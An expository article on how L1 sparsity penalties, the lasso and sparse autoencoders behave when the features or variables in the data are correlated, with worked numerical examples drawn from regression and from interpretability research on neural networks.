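# Sparsity penalties and interpretable features in neural networks when inputs are correlated

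## What are features, and what makes them sparse, correlated or entangled?

A sparsity penalty is a term that a modeller adds to a training objective to push most of the model's numbers to zero. The most common, the L1 penalty, is proportional to the sum of the numbers' absolute values. Statisticians have long used it in regression to select a few explanatory variables from hundreds. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to break trained neural networks into parts a person can understand, later adopted it in the hope that if a few non-zero numbers could describe a network's internal state, each might stand for one readable concept. But concepts in real data do not occur independently of one another. Text about Wimbledon is nearly always about tennis, so the penalty may be smaller when the model uses one number for both concepts instead of two.

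### Activations, neurons and features

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. The list is a vector $x$ with $d$ entries, or a point in a $d$-dimensional activation space. A language model has one such vector per layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). A neuron is one entry of the list after the layer's nonlinearity, often a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The neuron "fires" when its entry is above zero.

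In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reserve the word "neuron" for entries of a vector on which a nonlinearity acts separately, because this gives the axes of the space a special status. The entries of a word embedding, the vector that represents a word at the network's input, are not neurons in this sense. Someone could apply an invertible linear map to the embedding space and undo it in the next layer without changing the model, so there is no reason to expect any single entry to mean anything.

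Some neurons roughly stand for one concept, but many don't. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model with 512 neurons in its one nonlinear layer. One of those neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while one that responded only to Korean text would be monosemantic. If the polysemantic neuron's activation is 3.0, we can't tell from that alone which of the four kinds of text is present, and switching the neuron off to study Korean would also disturb whatever it does for HTTP requests.

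"Feature" is the usual word for what a neuron should represent, but the field has no settled definition of it. Elhage and colleagues considered three. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would qualify as readily as "cat". It could be any property that humans understand, but that would exclude a chemical regularity that a protein-folding network learned before any chemist discovered it. Or it could be a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, the definition they lean towards while admitting that it is slightly circular. In practice, most work on sparse methods uses the term more loosely, to mean a concept or property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in activation space.

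### A sum of a few directions

The standard model writes an activation vector as a weighted sum:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i a_i$$

Each $a_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$, with length 1, and $z_i \ge 0$ is the strength of that feature in this input. Most of the $z_i$ are zero. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". Tennis, each of the two players, a championship match, an event in England and a decisive victory all have non-zero strengths. Nearly every other feature, such as cats or algebraic geometry, has strength zero. The activation vector is the sum of the half-dozen directions with non-zero strengths, weighted by those strengths. Only this last step is linear. Working out from the words that a victory was decisive, for example, may take a very complicated function.

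The idea that networks represent features as directions is a hypothesis, called the linear representation hypothesis. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Some features fit the hypothesis badly. The days of the week may share a small subspace because their order matters (Monday lies between Sunday and Tuesday), and *Spectral Superposition* (2026) points out that treating such features as independent directions loses information.

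The equation allows the number of features $n$ to exceed the number of dimensions $d$. A network that stores more features than it has dimensions has them in superposition, and their directions cannot all be at right angles. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with three colours in a plane. Red is $(1, 0)$, green is $(-1/2, \sqrt{3}/2)$ and blue is $(-1/2, -\sqrt{3}/2)$, so the directions are 120 degrees apart. A dark red with strengths $(1/3, 0, 0)$ lands on the point $(1/3, 0)$. A salmon with strengths $(1, 2/3, 2/3)$ lands on the same point, because equal amounts of green and blue cancel part of the red. If at most two colours may be present at once, which rules out salmon and white, each point corresponds to exactly one mixture.

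Sparsity makes superposition workable. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

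The price is interference. If pure green is present and the next layer measures "redness" by taking the dot product of $x$ with the red direction, the answer is $-1/2$ and not 0. A ReLU removes a negative error like this one, and a negative bias in front of the ReLU can remove small positive errors as well. In many dimensions the errors can be small. For $n$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, the largest overlap between any two (their coherence) is at least

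$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}}$$

which gives 1/2 for the three colours but only about 0.04 for 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions. This is a floor, and a real network may sit well above it.

Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable because there are not enough neurons for each feature to have its own, but such neurons can also arise without it. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features A, B, C and D, each with a different correct next token. Suppose the features are equally common. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token correctly and guesses among three options the rest of the time, for an average cross-entropy loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires on A and B, the model always guesses between two options, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic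 neuron, even though the model has no superposition.

### Measuring sparsity: L0, L1 and L2

A feature is sparse if it is usually absent. Most positions in an image contain no dog's head, as Elhage and colleagues put it, and most tokens in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. When features are sparse, few of them are active on an individual input, because the average number of active features equals the sum of all the firing probabilities, whether or not the features are correlated. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built an artificial data set with 16,384 features, of which 34 are active on average, so the average feature fires on about 0.2% of samples.

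Three measures of a vector come up often, and I will use $z = (3, 0, -4, 0)$ as an example. It has a negative entry only because regression coefficients, unlike feature strengths, can be negative.

- The L0 count is the number of non-zero entries, here 2.
- The L1 norm is the sum of absolute values, $3 + 4 = 7$.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary length, $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$.

L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling $z$ would double a norm but leaves L0 at 2. A lower L0 means a sparser vector. Spreading the same L2 norm evenly over more entries raises the L1 norm. Both $(5, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5)$ have an L2 norm of 5, but their L1 norms are 5 and 10. For a fixed L2 norm, L1 is therefore a rough measure of how concentrated a vector is, with lower values meaning more concentrated. L0 is usually closer to what people want to measure, but it ignores the size of the nonzero entries.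 Changing one zero in $z$ to 0.001 raises L0 from 2 to 3 but L1 only from 7 to 7.001.

Much of the research on this subject concerns the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that reconstructs activations from a few active hidden units. The hidden units are called latents, and an SAE's L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Some papers also call the latents "features", which assumes that they match what the original network represents, though they may not.

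### Two meanings of "entangled"

People use "entangled" to mean two different things. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020), an experiment on 4,260 models, uses it for dimensions of a learned representation whose values have become statistically dependent across the data. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) treats a high cosine similarity between two learned directions, meaning a small angle between them, as a possible sign of entanglement.

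How often features fire together is a property of the data. If two features are independent and fire with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, both are active on a fraction $p_1 p_2$ of inputs. Correlated features are active together more or less often than that. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "December" and "Christmas", which occur together more often than they would by chance. Similarly, "animal" is present whenever "dog" is, but "dog" and "bird" never occur together as descriptions of one animal.

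Directional overlap is the cosine of the angle between $a_1$ and $a_2$, which equals their dot product when both vectors have length 1. Even in two dimensions, overlap and correlation can occur without each other.

Let $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (0, 1)$ be the directions of two features that always fire together, at equal strength $s$. The directions have zero overlap, but the features are perfectly correlated, and every activation has the form $(s, s)$. Someone who already knows the directions can read off both strengths exactly, since each dot product gives $s$ with no interference. But the directions can't be found from the data alone, because a single direction along the diagonal describes every point with one non-zero number, where the true features need two. Peng and colleagues note that no method can disentangle two features that coincide exactly. They give the example of a person whose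 window always shows a tree beside a sidewalk, and who might use one word, "sidewalktree", for both. The word becomes awkward only when a tree appears without a sidewalk.

Now let $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and let the features never fire together. Both vectors have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.6, which is a large overlap. The activations lie on two separate rays, so a plot shows both directions clearly, but the features' strengths are harder to read. When only feature 2 is present, at strength 1, the dot product with $a_1$ is 0.6, which looks like a moderately active feature 1. Subtracting 0.6 and applying a ReLU removes this false reading, but it also lowers the reading for feature 1 at strength 1 to 0.4.

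Correlation, in other words, mainly hurts the search for directions, and overlap mainly hurts the reading of strengths along directions that someone already has.

The usual correlation coefficient can be close to zero even when rare features are strongly dependent. Two features that each fire with probability $p$ and never fire together have a coefficient of $-p/(1-p)$. This is $-1$ when $p$ is 0.5, about $-0.11$ when $p$ is 0.1, and about $-0.001$ when $p$ is 0.001, although the features are mutually exclusive in all three cases. Small correlations are therefore weak evidence that rare features are independent.

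Part of the confusion may come from regression, where the two notions coincide. Each variable in a regression is a column of measurements, and the correlation between two variables is the cosine of the angle between their mean-centered columns. In a network, a feature's firing pattern is separate from its direction, and experimenters can set each independently. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses toy data in which all directions are orthogonal and only the firings are correlated. In a trained network the two may well be linked, since training can place features that fire together in related directions.

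### What would make a feature inspectable?

A feature is usually called "interpretable" when a person has looked at some inputs that activate it and seen a theme. This is a fairly weak standard, and it helps to split inspectability into three tests.

- Naming: a person can say what the feature stands for.
- Firing: the feature is active when the named concept is present, and only then.
- Intervention: changing the feature's value changes the network's behaviour in the way the name predicts.

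A neuron or a latent can pass the naming test and fail the firing test. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked a neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL to which GPT-4 had given the label "days of the week". It fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence, stayed silent on "Thursday" in another, and fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. The label came from inputs that already activated the neuron, and such inputs cannot reveal the ones it misses. Tian and colleagues call the missing half sensitivity, the probability that a feature fires on new text similar to its known examples. The other half is specificity: when the feature fires, is the concept really there? (The vocabulary is treacherous. Most authors say "recall" for the share of concept-bearing inputs on which the feature fires. Huang and colleagues treat the label as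 the prediction and the firing as the truth, so the same quantity is their "precision".)

For the intervention test, Huang and colleagues propose prompts such as "The year after Y is". If a neuron represents the year, setting it to its value for a different year should change the model's answer to match. A neuron can track a concept without the network using it, and only an intervention can show this.

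The "Arabic script" latent from Bricken and colleagues does well on the naming and intervention tests, but its firing is more specific than sensitive. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. However, it misses several instances of the Arabic prefix for "the", where a different latent fires. Setting the "Arabic script" latent to zero makes the model worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens, as the name would suggest.

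Correlation between features can make it hard to tell which one a latent detects. If "December" and "Christmas" appear together throughout the test text, a latent that detects one will also seem to detect the other, and only text that contains one without the other can reveal the mistake. Overlap between feature directions instead makes interventions hard to interpret. With the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, adding one unit of feature 1 also raises the reading on feature 2 by 0.6, so either feature could be responsible for a change in behaviour.

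A sparsity penalty contains no term for the naming, firing or intervention tests. It penalizes non-zero values, in the hope that the lowest-penalty description of an activation is also one that a person can name, rely on and act upon. That is easiest to believe when features fire independently and their directions barely overlap. When concepts occur together and share directions, does the penalty still recover features that pass these tests, or does it produce sparse mixtures that only look readable?

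## Why does an L1 penalty give exact zeros, and do they survive correlation?

Regression is the easiest place to test the penalty, because a person has already chosen and named the variables. There are no directions to find, and the penalty only has to give zeros to the variables that don't matter. Robert Tibshirani introduced the standard method, the lasso ("least absolute shrinkage and selection operator"), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection* (1996). Given $n$ observations of an outcome $y$ and a matrix $X$ with one column per variable, the lasso chooses the coefficients $b$ that minimize

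$$\frac{1}{2n}\|y - Xb\|_2^2 + \lambda \|b\|_1$$

where $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. All variables below are standardized to mean 0 and variance 1.

### One coefficient

With a single variable, let $z$ be the coefficient that least squares would give without a penalty. The lasso problem then amounts to choosing $b$ to minimize

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(z-b)^2 + \lambda|b|$$

Suppose $z$ is positive. To the right of zero the slope of this function is $b - z + \lambda$, which vanishes at $b = z - \lambda$. That point lies to the right of zero only if $z > \lambda$. If $z$ is smaller than $\lambda$, the function rises in both directions from $b = 0$. A small step to the right reduces the squared-error term at rate $z$ but raises the penalty at the faster rate $\lambda$, and a step to the left raises both. The minimum is then exactly at zero. The mirror-image argument covers negative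 $z$, and together they give the soft-thresholding function:

$$S_\lambda(z) = \text{sign}(z)\cdot\max(|z| - \lambda,\ 0)$$

With $\lambda = 0.3$, the L1 penalty turns $z = 0.2$ into 0 and $z = 1$ into 0.7. A ridge penalty, $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda b^2$, gives $z/(1+\lambda)$ instead, or about 0.15 and 0.77. The ridge penalty's slope shrinks to zero with $b$, so moving $b$ slightly from zero toward a nonzero $z$ always lowers the objective, but the L1 penalty's slope stays at $\lambda$ however small $b$ gets.

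That constant slope also causes shrinkage. The surviving coefficient is 0.7 instead of its unpenalized value of 1, and the latents of a sparse autoencoder shrink in the same way. An L0 penalty, which adds a flat $\lambda$ for every non-zero coefficient, would avoid this. The best choice is then to keep $z$ unchanged when $|z| > \sqrt{2\lambda}$ (0.77 here) and set it to zero otherwise, so 0.2 becomes 0 and 1 stays at 1. But with many correlated variables, minimizing an L0 penalty generally means searching over subsets of the variables, and $p$ variables have $2^p$ subsets. The lasso problem is convex, so a solver can find its minimum efficiently.

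### Several coefficients

When the variables are uncorrelated in the sample, the squared error splits into a separate term for each coefficient, so the lasso soft-thresholds each $z_j = x_j^\top y/n$ on its own. Adding more uncorrelated variables would not change the existing coefficients.

Correlation breaks this separation. If $r_{jk}$ is the correlation between variables $j$ and $k$, the lasso solution satisfies

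$$b_j = S_\lambda\Big(z_j - \sum_{k \ne j} r_{jk}\, b_k\Big)$$

for every $j$. The threshold now applies to whatever part of the relation between $x_j$ and $y$ the other variables leave unexplained, and the penalty has shrunk their coefficients too. Coordinate descent, a common lasso algorithm, cycles through the variables and applies this formula until the coefficients stop changing. A zero therefore means that the variable adds too little to what the others already explain, at this value of $\lambda$. It doesn't mean that the variable has nothing to do with $y$.

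### A wrong variable at every penalty

More seriously, an irrelevant variable can get a non-zero coefficient. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be uncorrelated, let $x_3$ correlate 0.6 with each of them, and let $y = x_1 + x_2$ with no noise. The right coefficients are $(1, 1, 0)$. However, the inner product with $y$, divided by $n$, is 1 for both $x_1$ and $x_2$ but $0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2$ for $x_3$.

As $\lambda$ falls from a high value, $x_3$ therefore enters first, at $\lambda = 1.2$. The two correct variables enter at $\lambda = 0.7$, when the coefficient of $x_3$ has reached 0.5. Below that point the solution is $b_1 = b_2 = 1 - \tfrac{10}{7}\lambda$ and $b_3 = \tfrac{5}{7}\lambda$. The table compares this solution with the one when $x_3$ has a correlation of only 0.4 with each of the others.

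| $\lambda$ | $(b_1, b_2, b_3)$, correlations 0.6 | $(b_1, b_2, b_3)$, correlations 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | (0, 0, 0.20) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 0.7 | (0, 0, 0.50) | (0.30, 0.30, 0) |
| 0.4 | (0.43, 0.43, 0.29) | (0.60, 0.60, 0) |
| 0.1 | (0.86, 0.86, 0.07) | (0.90, 0.90, 0) |

With correlations of 0.6, the wrong variable, $x_3$, has a non-zero coefficient at every penalty that leaves any coefficient non-zero. In a model that uses only $x_1$ and $x_2$, swapping 0.6 units of each for one unit of $x_3$ removes 1.2 from the L1 norm and adds 1. A swap of size $c$ therefore lowers the penalty by $0.2\lambda c$, but it raises the squared-error term by $0.14c^2$ because $x_3$ is an imperfect substitute. The decrease is linear in $c$ and the increase is quadratic, so a small enough swap lowers the total loss whatever the value of $\lambda$. With correlations of 0.4, the same kind of swap removes only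 0.8 from the norm and adds 1, so it never lowers the total loss.

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, proved the general version. Let $C_{11}$ hold the correlations among the relevant variables, $C_{21}$ the correlations between irrelevant and relevant ones, and $\beta_{(1)}$ the true non-zero coefficients. Their irrepresentable condition is

$$\big|\,C_{21}\,C_{11}^{-1}\,\text{sign}(\beta_{(1)})\,\big| < 1$$

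for every irrelevant variable. The rows of $C_{21}C_{11}^{-1}$ are the coefficients from regressing each irrelevant variable on the relevant ones, so the condition limits how well the relevant variables can "represent" an irrelevant one. In the example the left side is $0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2$, and the condition fails. At 0.4 it is 0.8, and the condition holds.

For a fixed set of variables, if the left side stays below 1 by some margin, the lasso finds the right zeros and signs with a probability that approaches 1 as the data grow, as long as $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero at a suitable rate. If the condition fails, no $\lambda$ achieves this, even one chosen after seeing the sample. More data doesn't help because the correlations cause the problem, not the noise.

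The signs of the true coefficients matter as well as the correlations. Zhao and Yu simulated 1,000 observations with $x_3 = \tfrac{2}{3}x_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}x_2 + \tfrac{1}{3}e$, where $e$ is noise. When the true coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ were 2 and 3, $x_3$ entered the model first and never left. When they were −2 and 3, the two contributions to the condition cancelled, and a suitable penalty set $x_3$'s coefficient to zero. The inputs had the same correlations both times, so you can't always tell from the inputs alone whether the lasso will work.

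Strong correlation alone does not cause the failure. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ also correlate 0.6 with each other, the left side of the condition drops from 1.2 to $1.2/1.6 = 0.75$, and the lasso recovers the right variables. Zhao and Yu showed that the condition holds whenever the number of relevant variables is fixed and every pair of variables has the same positive correlation below 1. The risk comes from an irrelevant variable that correlates with several relevant variables more strongly than they correlate with each other. A composite variable can do this. For example, a pupil's average mark correlates with the marks in maths and French even if those two are unrelated.

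Meinshausen and Yu (2008), in *Lasso-Type Recovery of Sparse Representations for High-Dimensional Data*, call the condition easy to violate, and Zhao and Yu's simulations support this. Zhao and Yu drew random correlation matrices and counted how many met the condition when all true coefficients were positive. With 32 variables, 83.1% of the matrices met it when 4 variables were relevant and 22.3% when 8 were. With 256 variables, 19.5% met it when 32 were relevant and none did when 64 were. The matrices came from a distribution that produces many sizeable correlations, so these percentages are not estimates for real data. The condition is guaranteed to hold for any data set in which all correlations are below $1/(2q-1)$ in absolute value by some margin, where $q$ is the number of relevant variables. This limit is 0.33 for two relevant variables but only about 0.05 for ten.

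The lasso fails here more at selecting variables than at estimating their coefficients. In the table, the coefficients approach $(1, 1, 0)$ as $\lambda$ falls, and at $\lambda = 0.1$ the wrong variable's coefficient is one-twelfth the size of the right ones. Ignoring small coefficients would leave the correct variables, but then the cutoff, not the penalty, would be separating relevant variables from irrelevant ones. Zhao and Yu found that in large samples the lasso selected variables no better than thresholding the least-squares coefficients, even when the irrepresentable condition held. The lasso seemed to have an advantage in small samples, and it still works when there are more variables than observations, where least squares has no unique solution.

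### Duplicates, and two opposite remedies

Suppose $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, and $y = x_1$. Predictions depend only on the sum $b_1 + b_2$, and so does the L1 penalty as long as neither coefficient is negative. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the optimal sum is 0.9, and $(0.9, 0)$, $(0, 0.9)$ and $(0.45, 0.45)$ are equally good. Coordinate descent that starts from zero gives all the weight to whichever copy it updates first, so a result of $(0.9, 0)$ reflects the order of the columns and isn't evidence that $x_1$ matters and $x_2$ doesn't. With near-copies the solution is usually unique, but small amounts of noise can determine which variable gets the weight.

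*Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) adds a squared L2 penalty to the L1 penalty to keep correlated variables together. When the sum of the coefficients is fixed, the sum of their squares is smallest if they are equal, so exact copies of a variable must get equal coefficients, and strongly correlated variables tend to enter or leave the model together. This removes the arbitrary choice between copies, but it doesn't help when the L1 penalty selects an irrelevant variable. In the example with correlations of 0.6, adding $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1)\|b\|_2^2$ to the objective at $\lambda = 0.1$ changes the solution from $(0.86, 0.86, 0.07)$ to about $(0.67, 0.67, 0.27)$, which gives the irrelevant third variable nearly four times as much weight.

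The opposite remedy is to discourage correlated variables from appearing together. Takada, Suzuki and Fujisawa (2018), in *Independently Interpretable Lasso*, use the penalty

$$\lambda\Big(\|b\|_1 + \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{j,k} R_{jk}\,|b_j|\,|b_k|\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the new term. In their experiments $R_{jk} = |r_{jk}|/(1-|r_{jk}|)$ for two different variables, which grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1, and $R_{jj} = 0$. In coordinate descent, the extra term raises the soft threshold of a variable that correlates with variables already in the model. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, it turns the solution of the 0.6 example into $(0.9, 0.9, 0)$, which has the right zeros.

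Takada and colleagues argue for this penalty on grounds of interpretability as well as accuracy. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated and $x_3 = (x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$, the models $y = 2x_1 + x_2$ and $y = x_1 + \sqrt{2}x_3$ make identical predictions. The lasso favours the second because its L1 norm is smaller (2.41 against 3). Takada and colleagues consider the first more readable because each coefficient describes a separate contribution. In the second, it is hard to imagine changing $x_1$ while $x_3$ stays fixed.

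They tested the method on 50 observations of 100 variables, arranged in ten groups. Variables in the same group had a correlation of 0.95, and ten variables were relevant, one per group. The lasso kept 34.1 variables on average and the new method kept 13.5. The distance between the estimated and true coefficients fell from 4.44 to 1.40. But much of this gain doesn't require knowing the correlations. SCAD and MCP, two penalties that level off for large coefficients and so shrink them less, kept between 13.4 and 14.6 variables. This fits Zhao and Yu's explanation that the lasso keeps irrelevant variables to compensate for shrinking the relevant ones too much.

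The design also suits the method, since the relevant variables were uncorrelated with each other and the irrelevant ones were near-copies of them. Takada and colleagues' theory predicts an advantage over the lasso in just this situation. Suppose instead that both variables in a correlated pair matter, with $y = x_1 + x_2$ and a correlation of 0.95. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the ordinary lasso gives about $(0.95, 0.95)$, close to the true $(1, 1)$. With $\alpha = 1$, the Independently Interpretable Lasso gives $(1.85, 0)$ or $(0, 1.85)$. This model is sparser and its one active variable is easy to name, but it omits one of the two variables that drive $y$.

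Each remedy therefore depends on an assumption that the data may not be able to confirm. The elastic net suits correlated variables that affect the outcome together, while the exclusive penalty suits groups in which one variable affects the outcome and the others are only correlated with it.

### Sparse layers and probes in deep networks

The last layer of a classifier is usually a linear model on top of the network's internal activations, so all of this applies to it. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) refitted only the last layer of trained networks, using an elastic net. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the original layer combines 2,048 activations for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A sparse layer could remain accurate with about 20 per class. The version Wong and colleagues chose for their tests scored 72.2%, compared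 with 74.0% for the dense original.

The sparse layer was easier for people to follow. Wong and colleagues showed crowd workers pictures of five randomly chosen activations that a layer used for a class, along with their coefficients but not the class name. The workers then picked which of three photographs they thought the model would score highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one, compared with 33% for guessing. This is good evidence that a short list helps people predict a model, though they were predicting the refitted model.

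It is weaker evidence that the short list is the right one. On a ten-class set of scene photographs, the dense layer scored 83.3% with all its activations, 83.6% with only the ten with the largest weights for each class, and 81.2% with only the others. So the activations outside the top ten carry nearly all the same information. The sparse layer fell to chance (10%) without its own top ten. It needs the activations it selected, but because the activations it had to choose from are so redundant, a different short list might have worked about as well.

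Sparse layers can still help find faults. Wong and colleagues examined a language model for detecting toxic comments that other researchers had retrained so that it would not treat mentions of identity groups as toxic. With a sparse last layer, words for such groups were prominent among the evidence *against* toxicity. Naming a feature doesn't replace testing its effect by changing the input. In one small test of this kind, adding "christianity" to a toxic sentence lowered its score from 0.52 to 0.49, enough to change its classification.

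Researchers also use L1 penalties to find which neurons encode a concept. They train a linear classifier, called a probe, on the activations of one layer to predict, say, whether a word is a noun, then rank the neurons by the size of their weights. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) compared L1, ridge and elastic-net probes with three other ranking methods on the language models BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R. They scored each method by how closely its top neurons agreed with those of the other methods, because nobody knows the true ranking.

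On parts of speech in BERT, the L1 probe's score for agreement with other methods fell from 0.545 in layer 6 to 0.395 in layer 12, the last. The elastic-net probe's score fell almost identically. The score fell only from 0.550 to 0.515 for a method that ranks each neuron separately by the difference in its mean activation with and without the concept. In XLM-R, the L1 probe's score dropped from 0.471 to 0.267, while the ridge probe's stayed at about 0.45. Fan and colleagues attribute this to highly correlated neurons in the last layers. Their explanation fits the duplicated-variable example, since an L1 probe has to choose among near-copies and a ridge probe doesn't. But they infer the correlation from the scores, which measure agreement between methods rather than correctness.

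The same experiments provide more direct evidence of redundancy. A classifier that used 100 randomly chosen BERT neurons identified parts of speech with 92% accuracy, compared with 96% for the 100 neurons that the L1 probe ranked highest. A zero weight in such a probe is therefore poor evidence that a neuron carries no information about the concept.

### Getting to exactly zero

Soft thresholding gives the exact minimum, but ordinary gradient descent, which people use to train most neural networks, rarely lands on it. In the earlier example with $z = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.3$, the minimum is at $b = 0$. With a step size of 0.1, each step replaces $b$ with $0.9b - 0.01$ while $b$ is positive. Starting from 0.2, ten steps bring $b$ down to 0.005, and the eleventh overshoots to −0.006. The slope of the penalty now has the opposite sign, so the next step raises $b$ to 0.045, and the cycle repeats.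 Smaller steps make the jumps smaller but don't stop them. The analyst is left with many tiny weights and has to choose a cutoff below which to treat them as zero.

Proximal gradient descent takes a gradient step on the squared error alone, then handles the L1 penalty by soft thresholding. The threshold is the step size times $\lambda$, which is 0.03 here. The first ten steps are the same as before. On the eleventh, the gradient step gives 0.024, which is under the threshold, so $b$ becomes exactly 0. It stays there because a gradient step from 0 reaches only 0.02.

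Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, used this idea to select input variables for a whole neural network. Their model adds a direct linear path from the inputs to the output:

$$f(x) = \theta^\top x + g_W(x)$$

Here $g_W$ is an ordinary network with weights $W$. The L1 penalty applies only to $\theta$, but no first-layer weight from input $j$ may exceed $M|\theta_j|$ in absolute value, so input $j$ drops out of the network entirely when $\theta_j$ reaches zero. Setting $M = 0$ gives the lasso, and a very large $M$ gives an ordinary network without a penalty.

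Training starts with a dense network and raises $\lambda$ gradually. Each update is a normal gradient step on all weights, followed by a proximal step that soft-thresholds $\theta_j$ and enforces the constraint. Lemhadri and colleagues found that going from dense to sparse generalized better than going from sparse to dense, the usual direction for the lasso.

In one test, they added 13 columns of random noise to the 13 variables in a data set on Boston house prices. The best model kept 13 variables, 12 of them real. But random noise is easy to reject because it barely correlates with the relevant variables. A column that averaged two of the real variables would have been a harder test, and the proximal step would not have made it easier. That step sets small weights to exactly zero but doesn't change the objective, which at $M = 0$ has the same minimum as the lasso, including any wrong variables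 the lasso selects.

Li, Gu and Ding (2020) proved in *The Efficacy of L1 Regularization in Two-Layer Neural Networks* that an L1 penalty on the output weights can keep a two-layer network's prediction error low even when the network has far more neurons than it needs. But a model can meet such an error bound with any of several correlated inputs, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the inputs with non-zero weights are the ones that matter.

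## How does a sparse autoencoder find features?

We don't have a list of the variables a network uses internally, so a sparse method has to find the feature directions as well as the strengths along them. Bruno Olshausen and David Field did this for images in 1996. They looked for a set of small patterns that could rebuild any patch of a natural photograph using only a few patterns at a time, and the patterns they found resembled the edge detectors of the visual cortex. Their method, sparse coding, is usually written as minimizing the lasso's objective over both the patterns and the coefficients.

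Sparse coding finds the coefficients for each input by solving a new optimization problem. A sparse autoencoder instead computes them in a single pass through one layer of weights. In 2022 Lee Sharkey and colleagues tried this on artificial activations with known features, in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. A year later Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to language models, as did Bricken and colleagues, whose "Arabic script" latent came from such an autoencoder.

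### One activation, step by step

The standard SAE, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) set it out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, has an encoder and a decoder:

$$h = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = \text{ReLU}(h), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Training minimizes the average over many activations of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

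Each latent has one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which determines when it fires, and one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ make up the dictionary. The entries of $h$ are the pre-activations.

Suppose an SAE has three latents in a two-dimensional activation space, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.6, -0.8)$. The encoder rows equal these directions, every latent has a bias of −0.2, $b_{\text{pre}} = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.4$. The SAE processes the activation $x = (2, 0.1)$ as follows.

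1. The dot products with the encoder rows are 2, 0.1 and −1.28.
2. Adding the bias gives the pre-activations 1.8, −0.1 and −1.48.
3. The ReLU turns these into the code $z = (1.8, 0, 0)$.
4. The decoder multiplies 1.8 by the direction $(1, 0)$, so $\hat{x} = (1.8, 0)$.
5. The squared error is $0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.05$ and the penalty is $0.4 \times 1.8 = 0.72$, for a loss of 0.77.

Gradient descent adjusts all the weights and biases to lower this loss. Training uses no labels, so any match between a latent and a concept must come from the data and the penalty on large codes.

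The decoder columns need a fixed length, usually 1. Otherwise, training could make the penalty arbitrarily small by lengthening the columns and shrinking the latent values, without switching off any latents. For example, if the first direction were $(100, 0)$, a latent value of 0.018 would give the same reconstruction, and the penalty would drop from 0.72 to 0.0072. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, give this as their reason for normalizing the columns.

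### Where the zeros come from

In the example, the ReLU produces the zeros. The L1 penalty only makes low pre-activations more likely. When a latent is active, the penalty pushes its pre-activation down at a constant rate $\lambda$, while the squared error pushes it up if the latent helps the reconstruction. Once the pre-activation falls below zero, the latent contributes to neither term, so neither term changes the pre-activation for that input.

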